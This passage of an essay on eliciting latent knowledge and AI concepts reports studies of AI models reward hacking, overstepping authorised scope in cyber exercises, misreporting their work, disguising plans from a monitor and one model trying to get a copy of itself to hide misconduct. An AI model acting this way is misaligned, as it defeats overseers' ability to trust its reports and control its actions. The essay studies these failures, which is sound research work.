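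Both methods could be much more useful to the vault's owner than a probe, since she could ask whatever occurred to her. But an oracle or a second personality is also a reporter, and people have to train it on cases where they know the answers. It might use the predictor's activations to work out what the footage will look like and then answer as a person watching that footage would, which would make it a human simulator with better access to the machine. To rule this out, researchers would need to test it on cases where the activations contain the truth and the footage is misleading.

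### Secrets that researchers plant

Other researchers have trained models to keep a secret and then tried to extract it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, as in the party game Taboo. The word appeared in neither the prompt nor the training data, so the model had to infer it.

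The team tried methods that use only the model's answers and methods that look inside the model. One method that looks inside, the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which words already score highest there. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Both kinds of method were effective at finding the secret word in what the researchers call a proof of concept.

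How far this applies to the vault depends on whether a planted secret resembles knowledge that an AI fails to report for other reasons. One similarity is that both affect what the system does, so both must be somewhere inside it. The Taboo model needs the secret word to choose good hints, just as the predictor needs information about the photograph to forecast the footage.

The Taboo model has learned to withhold a word it would otherwise say, and a clever question might elicit it. But a human simulator never uses the predictor's belief about the diamond. However the owner rephrased her question, it would tell her what she would conclude from the picture. The success of methods that rely on the model's answers is therefore weak evidence that they would work on simulators. Methods that examine the model's internals are more promising, because they could find the belief in the predictor and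 ignore the reporter.

Planted secrets are also unusually easy to recognise. The logit lens can display a single English word, but the predictor's information about the photograph may be spread over thousands of numbers with no obvious label. Researchers who planted the word also know when they have found it. The Taboo model learned to keep the word out of its answers but not out of its activations. An AI penalised in training whenever a probe detected such information might store it in a form the probe could not detect.

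Some cases arise without researchers deliberately creating them. Mallen and colleagues note that AI assistants tend to agree with their users' misconceptions, probably because developers rely too heavily on human feedback. If an assistant answers a neutral question correctly but gives the wrong answer to a user who has just stated a false opinion, it evidently had the information and answered according to the user's belief. This is some evidence that training on human approval makes models more likely to predict their evaluators' beliefs. However, the right answer may also have been a prediction, since a model predicting what a well-informed evaluator would say could have given the same answer.

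A better test would use a fact that nearly everyone has wrong but that a model needs to predict something else. Suppose doctors believe that a certain drug has no effect on balance, and a model trained on hospital records correctly predicts more falls among patients who take it. The test would work only if the records showed that the drug itself caused the falls and the model had learned this. If researchers asked the model whether the drug affects balance, a direct translator would say yes and a human simulator would say no.

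## Whether AI systems act on what they understand people to want

An honest AI could tell the vault's owner that she would be appalled if it put a photograph in front of the camera, and then do it anyway. This is logically possible, so experiments are needed to find out whether real AI systems behave this way. Researchers have produced a good deal of evidence since 2025, but the results are mixed.

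### What a telling case needs

Most failures to do what someone wanted have no bearing on this dispute. The system may have misunderstood the request, lacked the skill to carry it out, or lost track of it in the middle of a long job. A failure counts against the view that understanding brings compliance only if it meets three conditions:

- The system states correctly, when someone asks, what the person wanted.
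- It acts otherwise.
- Neither inability nor forgetting explains the difference.

To find out whether an AI understood what a user wanted when it acted, it is better to ask before the task starts, or to read what the AI writes while it works, than to ask afterwards. Suppose an AI tidying a shared folder deletes a colleague's files. If the user then asks, "Did I want you to delete those?", the question largely gives away the answer, and the AI may realise its mistake only at that point. Many models now write out their reasoning before they act, though this text may leave out some of what affects their choices.

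Inability is also a weaker excuse than it seems, because an AI that can't finish a task can usually say so. Similarly, if a student copies from her neighbour because she can't solve an exam problem, her inability explains the temptation, but she could have left the page blank.

To estimate how often telling cases arise, researchers also need to know how many chances the system had to misbehave.

### Cheating on scored tasks

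The best-known possible examples of AI systems understanding what people want but not acting on it involve reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend. In June 2025 METR, which evaluates AI systems' abilities, reported that recent models were exploiting flaws in how it scored programming tasks. When METR asked a model that had done this whether its conduct matched the user's intentions, its answer was no.

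METR also tried changing the instructions. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for MIRI, reprints the results:

| What METR asked for | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| The original task | 80% |
| Only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| No cheating | 80% |
| No reward hacking | 70% |
| No shortcuts, because researchers will use the code to fight Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

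All five figures are multiples of five, so there may have been as few as 20 attempts for each wording. If so, the difference between 80% and 95% is only three attempts and may be chance. But none of the four requests brought the rate close to zero. The model didn't have to guess that the user objected to cheating, because this was in its instructions.

METR asked its question after the model had acted, so the model may not have considered the user's intentions while it was working. A smaller study, *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, adapted one of METR's tasks and three other scenarios. Of the five models it compared, OpenAI's o3 reward hacked by far the most, often when its instructions forbade it. The models' behaviour was also quite sensitive to prompt wording, which makes it hard to infer a stable motive.

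*BAITBENCH* (2026) provides better evidence about timing. It planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined what the agents wrote about their work. Another model sorted the agents' remarks in 681 runs with reward hacking by how much awareness they showed. In 404 runs (59%), the agents identified the shortcut or questioned whether it was valid. They presented it as a successful strategy in 291 of those runs. In the other 113 (about 17% of the 681), they openly doubted it and submitted the result anyway. Most of the remaining 277 runs contained only weaker signs of awareness, such as remarks that the result might not hold up on new data.

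The 113 runs come closest to being clear evidence. The 291 are harder to interpret, because an agent that believed any way of raising the score was fair might present a shortcut as a success. In that case, it would have misunderstood what the user wanted. Rogero cites a similar result from Kunvar Thaman, who found an explicit rationale in the written reasoning for 72% of reward-hacking episodes and suggested that models often frame their exploits as legitimate problem-solving.

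*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) argues that the cheating is usually deliberate. It compares a model with a child learning the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A child may break the rule by accident, but models that cheat once almost always do it again. This repetition is good evidence that the cheating isn't accidental, but poor evidence that the models understand the rules, since a child who misunderstood the rule would also break it repeatedly. More convincingly, in some of the reasoning the study collected, models acknowledged the rules of a game and dismissed legitimate moves before cheating.

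Newer models still cheat. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task disallows.

The model cheated so often that METR couldn't reliably estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate is about 11 hours if the cheating attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes, and METR doesn't consider either figure robust. Excluding those attempts gives 71 hours but leaves no data for several of the longer tasks, which implies that the model cheated in every attempt at them.

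This pattern would fit a model that cheats when it can't do the work honestly. METR didn't report asking the model what the task's designers wanted, so the evaluation alone doesn't show that the model knew it was acting against their wishes. But OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. The model probably wouldn't have done that without some understanding that people would object.

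METR found it partly reassuring that the misconduct was open. If OpenAI's monitoring catches cheating, it would probably also catch worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR would worry more about a future model that showed much less bad behaviour, because it might have learned to hide it. This worry is sensible, but it makes good conduct hard to interpret, and researchers need some other way to tell whether a model has stopped misbehaving or is hiding it.

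### Going beyond what the user authorised

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, gave two reasons in a Wall Street Journal interview (republished in Mint, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*). The model pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using external tools and services when this might be unsafe, and it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done.

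Only the dishonesty is good evidence that the model acted against wishes it understood. If an AI gets past an obstacle without asking in order to finish a job, the user may be pleased or furious, depending on the obstacle. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", by which she meant giving up when a task gets difficult. An AI that oversteps may simply have misjudged what a particular user would allow. But hardly any user wants a false account of the work. Even a false account might come from confusion about what happened in a long job, and the published remarks don't establish how often it did.

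Tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra come closer to meeting all three conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute ran it in simulated cybersecurity exercises before its release. The model completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, though the institute ran GPT-5.5 on a smaller set of tests. Astra continued some attacks after it was explicitly told that anything not listed as in scope was off limits.

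The model's reasoning is more informative than these rates. The model sometimes concluded that an action was outside the permitted scope but took it anyway, arguing that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. It had understood the instruction before it acted, so forgetting can't explain what it did. The argument that nobody had explicitly forbidden the action is also one a literal-minded genie might make.

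The institute adds that it ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation. If the model thought its targets weren't real, it had some excuse for calling an attack harmless. It still failed to follow its instructions, as the institute points out, but it may not have believed the attack would upset anyone.

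### Whose wishes guide the choice

In all these cases, researchers have to infer what a model knew from its words. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed what a model believed about people's wishes and measured how much its behaviour changed to match.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to know whether a model does what its developers want or what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work in training. When the developers and the grader favour the same thing, the model behaves the same way whichever it follows. So the researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other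 learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a programming job that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

They did this with early and late versions of o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
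|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Percentages can hide a change when rates are near 0% or 100%, so for their main measurements the researchers used log-odds, where

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

For the late version, the odds of a broken promise were about 68 times higher when the grader rewarded task completion (logit(0.87) − logit(0.09) ≈ 4.2). For the early version, they were only about twice as high (a logit difference of about 0.75).

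In the 9% condition, the late version nearly always kept its promise, although it had learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. It did so because it thought honesty would be rewarded. The researchers devoted similar amounts of text to leadership and the grader, so the model had about as much opportunity to learn what leadership wanted as what the grader rewarded.

To test whether the method favours the grader regardless of whom a model was trained to please, the researchers trained three other models to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which model was which. The researchers still can't exclude a hidden difference between the sets of documents, and in some settings the models rarely recalled the documents' contents.

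OpenAI never released these versions of o3, so the results show the effects of this kind of training before anyone tries to correct them. Højmark and colleagues call the user, the grader and the developer natural abstractions. If they are right, a model will usually have all three concepts. Which one guides its choices will depend on what it is rewarded for, and in this run the grader's influence grew as training went on. An AI's tendency to seek an evaluator's approval can therefore affect its actions as well as distort its answers.

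### Stated values and chosen actions

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared the values that models stated with the actions they chose, and found that the two often didn't match. GPT-4o-mini had the highest agreement score, 0.653, while GPT-3.5-turbo mostly scored below 0.25. Both models are now old.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tests whether models' advice promotes the values they rated as appropriate for it. For 4,941 situations in which someone asks for advice, each model rated whether good advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral about each of ten values, including security, achievement and benevolence. The model then wrote the advice, and another model judged which values it promoted. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and random labels score about 0.30, four models scored between 0.44 and 0.48. Asking them to reason first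 slightly lowered agreement in three of the four and slightly raised it in Gemini 3 Flash.

These poor scores probably exaggerate the problem. A short piece of advice can't promote every value that bears on a situation, and the scoring treats any value the advice omits as neutral. Rakshit and colleagues also measured the distance between stated and expressed values. For GPT-4o without prior reasoning, the average gap was about a third of a step, where one step separates "encourage" from "neutral". Advice that was off by one step on about three values in ten would produce a gap of that size, without the model necessarily ignoring anyone's wishes. The "actions" being scored were also only written advice.

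GPT-4o often mentioned the values of achievement or power in its reasoning but left them out of its advice, whereas it usually kept security. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that later training teaches models to prefer socially acceptable answers. If so, the models recognise more considerations than they act on, though a tactful human adviser would also leave some of them out.

### Ordinary requests

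Researchers designed most of these experiments to provoke failures. *BAITBENCH* planted its shortcuts, the AI Security Institute left out safeguards, and Højmark and colleagues used models without safety training. Such experiments can show whether a failure is possible, but their failure rates are a poor guide to how often models fail in everyday use.

Rates of misconduct vary widely with the task. METR found reward hacking in only 18 of GPT-5's 789 attempts at METR's research and software tasks, or 2.3% (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, *EvilGenie*, 2025). According to Rogero, METR also found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of another set of tasks. In one collection of real conversations between programmers and coding agents, the research organisation Transluce judged the misconduct in nearly 2% to be flagrant or highly consequential. Less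 serious misconduct, such as overstating how well a job had gone, was much more common.

Low cheating rates show only that models usually avoid one kind of bad behaviour. To see whether a model follows intent over wording, we need requests where the two differ. Suppose a user asks an AI to correct the date in the third paragraph of a letter, but the only wrong date is in the second. A system that followed the wording would change a correct date or report finding no error, while one that followed the intent would correct the date in the second paragraph and tell the user.

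People make slips like this all the time, and language models usually cope with them. When someone asks a model to shorten an essay, it doesn't delete the conclusion just because that is quickest. This is evidence that the concepts in a request guide what models do, but researchers rarely count it because nobody builds a test around correctly edited letters. If understanding had no influence on conduct, we would expect ordinary requests to go wrong far more often.

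But developers reward helpful answers, so a model that cared only about its grader would edit the letter just as well. To tell the two apart, researchers would need cases where following the user's intent earns no reward or reduces it. A good example would be a model reporting a flaw in its own scoring when it could have exploited it. GPT-5 may have noticed a way to cheat and declined in some of its 771 clean attempts, but the number is unknown and would be very useful to have.

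### Training the failures away

Recent results suggest that, for many familiar failures, it is fairly easy to make an AI system's understanding guide its conduct. This should be hard if understanding rarely guides conduct. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for ways to train ten failures out of small language models. The failures included deception, reward hacking and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on a single chip and tried to improve on the result.

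The agents tried to raise scores on three to five tests for each failure. The study scored each test by how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline),

and combined the tests with a geometric mean, so a method got zero if it left any one of them unimproved. A method also had to avoid significantly damaging the model's general abilities.

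For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents never saw. The methods the researchers selected for further testing mostly reduced failures in longer conversations that probed for misconduct, and they still helped in models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements were often partial. In two sycophancy runs with the full system, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

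The rules forbade training a model on a stronger model's answers. About three quarters of the methods used text that the model itself had generated, and for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The model could therefore already give the right kind of answer, and training made it do so more often. This is what one would expect if the model already had the relevant concepts and training only had to strengthen their connection to its choices.

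Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to what developers do. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had received only part of its usual training in good conduct. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that brought the early version's safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Published training pipelines use hundreds of thousands of examples or more. However, Sonnet chose its examples to do well on the audit that produced these scores, while Anthropic trained the released model for many other purposes too.

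However, the models may have learned only what graders reward. Højmark and colleagues raise this possibility about safety training in general. If developers train against a model's misbehavior, the model may just revise its beliefs about what gets rewarded in that kind of situation. Chen and colleagues partly guarded against this with the unseen tests, and in the Opus experiment they rejected any training data that made the model more inclined to notice that it was being evaluated. They didn't check whether the improvements would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that made o3 more attentive to its grader.

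Their own research agents also misbehaved. The rules banned certain kinds of training data, and a monitor reviewed every proposal. Of 1,601 methods, the researchers confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent had only resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In eight, though, an agent tried to disguise a plan that it knew the monitor would reject. Those eight seem informative, since an agent has no reason to disguise a plan unless it understands the rule. They make up only 0.5% of all the methods, even though the agents had strong reasons to want a high score. The true figure could be higher if the monitor missed some cheating.

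### How narrow training spreads

Some of the best evidence that human concepts shape how AI systems behave comes from training that went wrong. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The training examples contained only code, yet the model's answers to unrelated questions sometimes included dangerous advice or claims that AIs should enslave humans. It gave such answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

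They also trained another copy of the model on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. That copy showed almost none of the wider misbehaviour. If the model had only learned a habit of writing certain lines of code, both copies should have changed in the same way. Their training differed in whether writing the code meant betraying the user or helping them.

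In November 2025 Anthropic reported something similar about reward hacking. According to Rogero's summary, models that learned to reward hack in training also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. The researchers greatly reduced these other behaviours by telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. The model could still exploit the same tasks, but now with permission. Rogero notes that nobody understands well why this works, and later research has found gaps in it.

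A natural explanation is that both models already had a concept of something like wrongdoing, which covers careless sabotage, lying and cheating. Training that rewards one example strengthens the model's tendency toward wrongdoing in general. Alternatively, the model may adopt the character of someone who would behave this way, which also depends on human concepts.

Both sides can use these results. People who think human concepts make it easier to give an AI the right goal can cite them as evidence that training changes concepts as well as habits, and that a small amount of training can change how a model behaves generally. Developers should be able to use the same mechanism to spread good conduct from a few examples. The misbehaviour also makes sense in human terms, as Carlsmith predicted.

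But a developer could also set off this spread by accident. Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained the model on programming tasks they knew it could exploit, to study the effects, but other developers might reward the same exploits without noticing them. The model's grasp of right and wrong seems to have made things worse in Anthropic's study, because a system with no concept of cheating might have exploited the tasks without behaving badly elsewhere. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the model only by chatting with it would have thought the problem was solved.

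Training sometimes spreads a category that no developer had in mind. Rogero recounts that OpenAI tried to give its models a "nerdy" personality, using an automated scorer that happened to prefer answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. The models learned to mention them, OpenAI trained newer models on their answers, and several versions of ChatGPT ended up seemingly obsessed with goblins. This would have looked like an alien drive to someone who didn't know about the scorer.

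People noticed the goblins because people have a word for goblins. Researchers usually test for unwanted effects of training by looking for things they can name, such as deception or sabotage. If the effects of some training also spread in ways that match no human concept, these tests could easily miss them.

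## What happens when an AI's concepts go beyond human ones

Even if an AI's concepts match its owner's today, they may stop matching as it learns more. When chemists gave up phlogiston, they sorted substances differently, and questions about how much phlogiston a metal contained no longer had answers. If the vault AI went through a similar change, a translator built for its old concepts might stop working, and a goal stated in those concepts might no longer refer to anything. Friedl and colleagues' theorems about honesty don't address this problem, because they assume that the AI and its evaluator share all their variables.

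The risk probably depends on the concept. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that everyday concepts will survive, since people today have much the same concept of a dog as the ancient Greeks did, while concepts of fundamental physics have changed completely. It also warns that an AI could suddenly develop new concepts that break a working translator. Diamonds are a useful test case because they belong to both everyday life and physics.

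### The diamond maximiser

Yudkowsky's example is an agent whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond seems easy to define. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* measures it by counting the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent has unlimited computing power, so any remaining difficulty must come from the goal itself.

Suppose programmers build the agent in 1900, before anyone knows about atomic nuclei. Every hypothesis the agent can consider describes the universe as made of indivisible atoms, and represents each carbon atom as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms bonded to it. The programmers can then write the goal in one line that counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects.

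But real atoms have parts. When the agent sees the results of experiments in nuclear physics, it can't conclude that carbon atoms contain protons, because none of its hypotheses allow this. The simplest remaining explanation is that a gigantic computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating nuclear physics and controlling what the agent's camera shows. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the supposed simulation. It isn't clear what it would do, but there is no reason to expect it to make many real diamonds.

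A more flexible agent could accept nuclear physics, but its new model might not contain any type-6 objects. The number of them would then be zero whatever it did, so the agent would have no reason to prefer one plan to another.

The sensible response would be to decide that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this rebinding the goal and says that nobody has even a candidate formula for it. The ontology identification problem is how to find human concepts in an AI's model without knowing in advance how the model represents the world or what the world is ultimately made of.

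Rebinding also raises questions that didn't arise under the old goal. An atom of carbon-14 has two more neutrons than carbon-12 but forms the same bonds, so the agent must decide whether it counts as carbon. About one in 90 carbon atoms in a natural diamond is carbon-13, so an agent that accepted only carbon-12 would consider every natural diamond slightly impure. Arbital compares this to the question of how much people should care about chimpanzees, which have some parts of a human mind but not others. Learning more about brains won't settle that question by itself.

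The agent could ask its programmers what they meant, but it would first have to identify them. If it defines a programmer as a certain arrangement of indivisible atoms, it has the same problem again.

According to Arbital, the problem is likely to arise well before an AI overturns physics, when it merely finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds, so the example is less remote than it may seem. A commenter on the article raises a better objection, that the problem is an artefact of the toy example. The example tempts people to define "diamond" by hand, which everyone agrees won't work for real goals. If an AI learned what "diamond" refers to from experience, it can use the same method to find diamonds again after its model of physics changes.

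This objection fits language models well, since they learned the word "diamond" from text about engagement rings as well as carbon atoms. But it mainly concerns the AI's understanding of the word. An AI whose objective depends on an old pattern of activations could update its concept of a diamond perfectly and still pursue whatever that pattern now responds to.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

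An early proposal for updating the goal itself comes from Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He considers an agent with an old model, in which its programmers have defined a goal, and a new model that it now believes. His method matches each state s of the new model to states t of the old one, with a probability φ(t | s) for each match. A state's new value is the average value of its matches:

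U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t).

To find the probabilities, de Blanc looks for two maps, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other as closely as possible. The agent should get about the same result whether it uses the new model throughout or converts a new state into an old one, predicts the result of an action in the old model, and converts the answer back. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

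His example is an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best maps that de Blanc's program found in ten runs matched the squares as follows:

| Square in the new corridor | Matching square in the old corridor |
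|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The fifth square therefore gets a value of 1 and the others get 0, so the agent still goes to the right end, as desired.

The method looks less impressive if the goal is in the middle of the corridor. If the agent originally wanted to stand on the second square, its new goal would give the second square a value of 1 and the third about 0.5, although nothing about the corridor makes the third square half as good. Some information also gets lost. If the agent converts the middle square of the new corridor to the old model and back, it has only a 28% chance of getting the same square. De Blanc says that converting a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it, which is true of the ends but not of the middle.

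The method could do much worse in the vault. An old model might have two states, "diamond there" and "diamond gone", which produce different pictures. The new model adds a third, in which the diamond is gone and a photograph of it is in front of the lens. If the AI can only wait, the best match for the new state is "diamond there", because both produce the same picture. The AI would then value the photograph as highly as the diamond.

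De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He wrote the paper to start a discussion, and its corridor example shows clearly what a solution has to do.

Another approach, which Yudkowsky calls rescuing the goal, is to look for what the old goal referred to. Many eighteenth-century scientists thought that heat was an invisible fluid called caloric. One who wanted a warm house would still have kept his fire burning after learning that caloric didn't exist. He wanted whatever warmed his hands and made his thermometer rise, which turned out to be the motion of molecules.

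The same approach gives a better answer in the vault. When the owner said "diamond", she was referring to the stone that caused the picture on ordinary nights, so the photograph doesn't count. Arbital similarly suggests identifying diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds. Engineers would need a world model that represents causes in a form they can read, and they would have to choose the right cause, since the lamp, the lens and the stone all help to cause the picture.

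Some goals can't be rescued like this. In Wentworth's example, a man values the happiness of ghosts. He may have heard creaking at night and thought it was his grandmother's ghost. If the roof timbers made the noise, he won't start caring whether the timbers are happy. The homeowner's goal could be rescued because molecular motion had the properties he wanted from caloric. To rescue a goal, an AI therefore has to know which properties of the old concept mattered and why.

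### How far examples can extend a concept

To avoid settling every such case by hand, engineers would like an automatic method that takes a trained predictor and some labelled examples and finds the owner's concept in the predictor. There is an argument that no such method can be both safe and useful, though nobody has turned it into a proof.

Suppose a method always meets two requirements:

- Safety. It never answers "yes" when the right answer is "no", although it may answer "no" when the right answer is "yes".
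- Reach. It correctly answers "yes" in at least one case that its examples don't cover.

Engineers could add each new "yes" to the examples, train a new predictor and run the method again. Since the method never gives a wrong "yes", the new examples would be as reliable as the old ones. If it always found another case, the engineers could repeat the process until it had covered them all. A few thousand ordinary nights in the vault would then be enough to settle whether the diamond is "there" in situations so strange that the owner would have to decide what she meant by the word. Her decision would depend on what she wants the diamond for. The examples contain no information about that, so according to this argument the method can't exist.

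One reply is that the method could stop before resolving the strange cases, and the AI could choose only plans for which the answer is clearly "yes". For example, an owner who wants her diamond kept safe doesn't need to know whether it would still be the same diamond after being taken apart and reassembled, as long as the AI's plan doesn't take it apart.

But it may be hard to know when to stop without knowing what people care about. Suppose an AI surgeon has learned from examples what a healthy dog is. It finds a plan that would replace every molecule in the dog with its mirror image. The dog would look normal and all its organs would work, but it would starve because it couldn't digest ordinary food. Doing the same to a diamond would be harmless. So would rotating the dog, although a reflection is geometrically about as simple as a rotation. Examples from a vet who had never heard of mirror-image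 molecules wouldn't teach the AI which of these changes matters.

A cautious method could refuse to answer any question about reflections. This would rule out some harmless plans for diamonds, which the owner could accept. But if the method had to be equally cautious about everything unfamiliar, it might reject nearly every useful plan.

The argument also has weaknesses that don't depend on stopping early. Finding new cases in every round doesn't guarantee covering them all. If the examples cover 10% of cases and successive rounds add 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, the method will never get beyond 30%. A realistic method would also make mistakes. If each round had an independent 1% chance of introducing an error, the chance of getting through 100 rounds without one would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. So a method could be safe enough to use once but not to repeat indefinitely.

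The missing information could also come from the predictor. A predictor that models dog owners as well as dogs may have learned that the owners want their dogs to be able to eat. And if a concept is a natural abstraction, the examples only have to distinguish it from a few other candidates. The argument is therefore strongest against a method that uses a narrow predictor and is supposed to work for every concept without ever making a mistake. It gives little reason to doubt that a less ambitious method could help the vault's owner.

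### Teaching AI concepts to grandmasters

If an AI's concepts go beyond people's, people could also try to learn them. The best evidence that this can work comes from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) recovered many human chess concepts from its network, although it had never seen a human game. But it may also have had other concepts.

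In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people lacked. They searched for patterns in AlphaZero's activations that were stronger in the sequences of moves it preferred than in those it considered and rejected. As a student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than a fifth of the time. They kept a concept only if it was teachable, meaning that the student improved on new examples of it after training on others. They removed 97.6% of the candidates at this stage. They also removed 27.1% of the rest because the patterns didn't distinguish AlphaZero's games from human games well enough.

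Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Next, they studied the moves AlphaZero would have played and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
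|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying and 47% afterwards. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report that the average improvement was statistically significant. A cruder test, which counts only whether each score rose or fell, gives weaker evidence. If studying had no effect and scores were equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight of the ten scores that changed would have risen about one time in 18.

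In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward to provoke a small pawn move, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakens the black king enough for White to sacrifice a queen later and still come out ahead. Without the pawn move, that sacrifice would lose the game. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles based on this concept before studying and two of four afterwards.

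It is hard to tell whether the grandmasters learned particular concepts or just got better at guessing how AlphaZero plays. Schut and colleagues, who call the study a proof of concept, acknowledge that the lessons may have prompted the grandmasters to look for more complex and counterintuitive moves in general. They compared the student network with one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but made no such comparison for the grandmasters.

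The preprint's claim that AlphaZero's knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp" is too strong. The researchers tested only concepts that another network could learn from examples, so they may have excluded those people would find hardest. Chess also makes teaching unusually easy, since the grandmasters and AlphaZero start with the same pieces, rules and definition of winning.

Even so, the grandmasters probably learned something nobody could put into words for them. The researchers never told them which concept a puzzle illustrated, and admit that their own descriptions of the concepts may be incomplete. This result is encouraging for people who want to learn from AI, but less useful to the vault's owner, who wants an answer right away and may not have a grandmaster's talent.

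### Whether a translation must exist

The owner might still hope that some translation of the AI's beliefs always exists, however hard it is to find. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known argument for something like this in his 1974 essay "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme". He argued that it makes no sense to suppose that someone has a set of concepts wholly untranslatable into ours.

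To find out what a stranger believes, we have to interpret what she says, and we can't begin without assuming that most of her beliefs about her surroundings are true. If she says the same word whenever it rains, we take the word to mean rain. We can discover that she disagrees with us about something only after matching most of her sentences with ours. If we couldn't match any of them, we would have no evidence that her sounds were a language.

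Davidson also considered a possible way around this. Perhaps we could translate the language of Saturn, and the Saturnians could translate the language of Pluto, even though we couldn't. He asked how we would know that what the Saturnians were doing was translation. The same question applies to each link in a chain of simpler AIs meant to help us understand a very advanced one.

Davidson's argument helps the owner less than it seems to. The AI's correct predictions of the footage are evidence that it has information about the vault, whether or not anyone can interpret its statements. He might have refused to call this information a belief, but the owner would still want to know what it implied about her diamond.

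The argument is also strongest against a total failure of translation. An AI could agree with people about doors, dogs and the weather and still use one variable, essential to running the vault, that has no counterpart in any human language. People might be able to add a word for it, as physicists did for entropy in the 1860s, but they would be learning a new concept instead of translating it into an old one. Even if a translation exists in principle, it could be millions of pages long.

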